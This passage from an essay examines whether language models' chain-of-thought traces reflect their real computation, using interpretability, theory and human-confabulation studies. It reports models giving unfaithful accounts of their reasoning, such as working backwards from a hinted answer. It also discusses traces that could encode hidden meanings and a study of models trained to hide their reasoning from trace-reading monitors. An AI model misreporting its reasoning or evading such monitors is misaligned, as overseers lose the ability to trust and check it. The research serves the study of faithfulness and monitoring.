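The third model wrote a search through the wrong maze and then printed a correct path through the right one. After training on another type of maze, which contains loops, the model with swapped traces solved 95% of a set of cave-like mazes it hadn't trained on, compared with 62% for the model with correct traces. Mixing swapped traces in with correct ones lowered accuracy at first, but it recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. The researchers suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more for training than their meaning. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) similarly concludes that the model may need only a regular pattern to fit.

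Further training with rewards for correct paths didn't reliably improve the traces. For one model trained on correct traces, accuracy on a set of mazes rose from 41% to 64%, but the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 89% to 52%.

Swapped traces helped greatly with mazes despite being irrelevant to the problem, but they slightly hurt accuracy on the school arithmetic problems. Puduppully and colleagues' model with swapped traces solved 82% of problems with up to 15 operations, while a model that wrote no trace solved 88%. At exactly 15 operations, the figures were 20% and 25%, compared with 99% for the model trained on correct traces. Nobody has a settled explanation for the difference between mazes and arithmetic.

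In another test, the researchers scrambled the words in the first part of each training trace and left the rest intact. A model trained with the first 30% of sentences scrambled never wrote a trace that passed the check, yet it solved 75% of 15-operation problems. The readable part of the trace presumably accounted for much of this accuracy. A trace can therefore be invalid as a whole and still contain steps that the model needs.

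The swapped maze traces are a clearer case. A search through one maze gives no reason to believe anything about the path through another, so the model's answer can't have been based on its trace in the sense that matters for justification. The trace could at most have been a cause, as the sight of Sylvia was in Plantinga's example. Even that is uncertain, because the experiment compared models with different training and didn't remove the trace from a trained model. The models were all small, but the researchers got broadly similar results when they trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model the same way.

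### Looking inside while the model works

Lindsey and colleagues could observe part of what produced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 plus 59. They replaced pieces of the network with simpler components whose activity they could interpret, and traced which components influenced which. One route estimated the sum at about 92. Another responded to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and indicated a last digit of 5. Together these point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. The last-digit component was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal volume from the year the journal began, a task not written as a sum.

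The model therefore based its answer on something that supports it, although no textbook teaches the method. Its false explanation, about carrying the 1, obviously came from its training text, which includes many textbook explanations of carrying but nothing about what happens inside this network.

The same study found a reasoning trace that didn't match the model's computation. The researchers asked the model to find the cosine of a large number, multiply it by 5 and round down, and added that they had got 4 by hand. The model can't calculate such a cosine internally. Its trace gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied that by 5 to get 4. The researchers traced the 0.8 back to the 4 in the question, which the model had in effect divided by 5. The model had therefore derived the cosine from the answer, the reverse of the order shown in its trace. When the researchers asked instead for the square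 root of 0.64, which is also 0.8, they found that the model worked it out from the 0.64, as its trace showed.

The two traces look equally plausible, and cutting or altering the text would not easily tell them apart. If someone changed the 0.8 to 0.6 in either trace, the model might well write that 5 times 0.6 is 3, because its last step does depend on that number. The fault is one step earlier, in how the model got the 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues could find it because they looked inside the model, but they chose a few examples to study closely and don't say how often this happens.

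### Why some answers need written steps

There is also good evidence that models often need their traces, because a single pass through the network has a fixed depth. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer with 50 layers can do at most 50 layers of sequential work before it produces a token. But it takes its own tokens as input, so by the time it has written 200 tokens, a calculation may have passed through as many as 10,000 layers.

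In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much writing intermediate steps adds to what a transformer can compute. Suppose someone repeatedly swaps pairs among five cups, and the model must output where each cup ended up. If a widely believed conjecture about circuits is true, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in a single pass for sequences of every length. The task becomes easy if the model can write down the arrangement after every swap, because each step then depends only on the last arrangement and the next swap. More generally, they proved that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computers can solve efficiently, when the number of written steps is limited by some fixed power of the question's length.

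Even Højer, who denies that language models reason, accepts that writing steps lets them compute more. But the theorem proves only that some setting of a network's weights can solve the problem. It doesn't guarantee that training will find that setting, or require the written steps to look any particular way to a reader.

That last point explains how a trace can be necessary even though its words don't mean what they seem to. Five cups can be arranged in 120 ways. A model could learn to use a different food's name for each arrangement, and write "soup, bread, olives, soup, rice" as it followed the swaps. The model would need every word of what looked to a reader like a shopping list, and changing "olives" to "cheese" would generally change the answer. The answer would be based on the list by McCain's test, and somebody who knew which food stood for which arrangement could even check the list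 as a derivation. The same could happen less visibly if the words formed sensible sentences about something else.

Printing a row of dots before answering can also help a model. For *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers on a number puzzle. The models solved it reliably if they printed the dots first, but not if they answered at once. Since every dot is the same, the dots can't carry a result from one step to the next the way the names of foods can. They only give the network more places to do work in parallel. The models needed special training to use the dots, which may be why dots didn't help Lanham and colleagues' model.

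A useful trace might mislead in three ways: its words might stand for something else, they might only make room for hidden work, or they might follow an answer already reached. The rewording experiment is evidence against the first, a private code, in the model that Lanham and colleagues tested, although a newer model could differ. The theorem helps explain their other result, that altering the trace changes more answers on harder questions. When a question takes more sequential work than one pass allows, the model has to put the intermediate results somewhere, and the trace is the obvious place. For example, a model doesn't need to write out any divisions to factor 1591 if "1591 = 37 × 43" was in its training text, but it may need to for a number whose factors weren't.

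Scott Emmons and colleagues found practical support for this in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They made tasks hard enough that models had to reason in writing, and tried to get the models to hide what they were doing from another model that read the traces. The models could learn to do this only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people. Traces are therefore most likely to contain the reasoning that produced the answer when problems are hard, but Puduppully and colleagues' model also made the most errors in its traces on hard problems.

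### People who misreport their reasons

People also give wrong reasons for their choices. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 shoppers which was the best made. The pairs were identical, but from left to right they got 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the votes. Shoppers said they chose based on the knit or the weave. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it had affected them when the researchers suggested it.

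Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation infer a plausible cause from common beliefs about why people choose things, rather than observing what caused their choice. In several studies, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation named much the same causes as the participants. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 fits this explanation well, since it is the usual description of how people add.

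In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches immediately, and no more than about a quarter even on a generous count that included later suspicions. Many justified the choice with features of the face they had rejected. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers called this choice blindness.

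These failures resemble Turpin and colleagues' results, but the models' failures are harder to excuse. A model has the professor's remark in its input the whole time it is writing, whereas a shopper has no record of how the position of the stockings affected her. The shoppers also gave their reasons after choosing, so they are closer to the model that explained its addition afterwards than to a model that writes a trace first.

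Unfaithful traces don't always count against machine knowledge, because people can misreport their reasons for believing something and still know it. A woman who recognises her brother in a crowd knows that it is him, even if she wrongly thinks she recognised him by his nose rather than his walk. The same applies to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer of 95. If a system can know sums at all, a mistaken explanation about carrying doesn't take that knowledge away, because the answer rests on a calculation that supports it.

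But the stockings and the photographs don't support the conclusion, because the participants' answers weren't knowledge to begin with. The shoppers who said the pair on the right was the best made were wrong, and the people looking at faces were expressing a preference. Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment that is a better parallel. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord and set it moving, and they typically found the solution within a minute. Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord when he asked how they had thought of it. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees.

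These people did know that swinging the cord would work. They were mistaken about where the idea came from, but they believed it because they understood how a weighted cord swings, and they could have explained that correctly. A hint might act on a model in the same way, by suggesting an answer that the model then checks. If so, the model can know the answer even though its trace omits the hint. But if the model would have accepted any answer that the professor favoured, its answer depends only on the professor's word, whatever reasoning appears in its trace. It could still know the answer if the professor was reliable, just as people learn from experts, but in Young's experiment the hinted answer was always wrong.

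So a misreported reason doesn't by itself show that a person or a model lacks knowledge, but it removes one ground for crediting them with it. If a good argument in a model's trace turns out to have played no part in its answer, anyone who credited the model with knowledge because of that argument needs other evidence, such as a record of right answers on similar questions. We have such evidence for the woman who recognises her brother, since she has hardly ever been wrong about him. A philosopher who thinks that knowing always requires being able to give one's real reason would have to deny that she knows it is him, and could deny the model knowledge on the same ground without treating machines more harshly than people.
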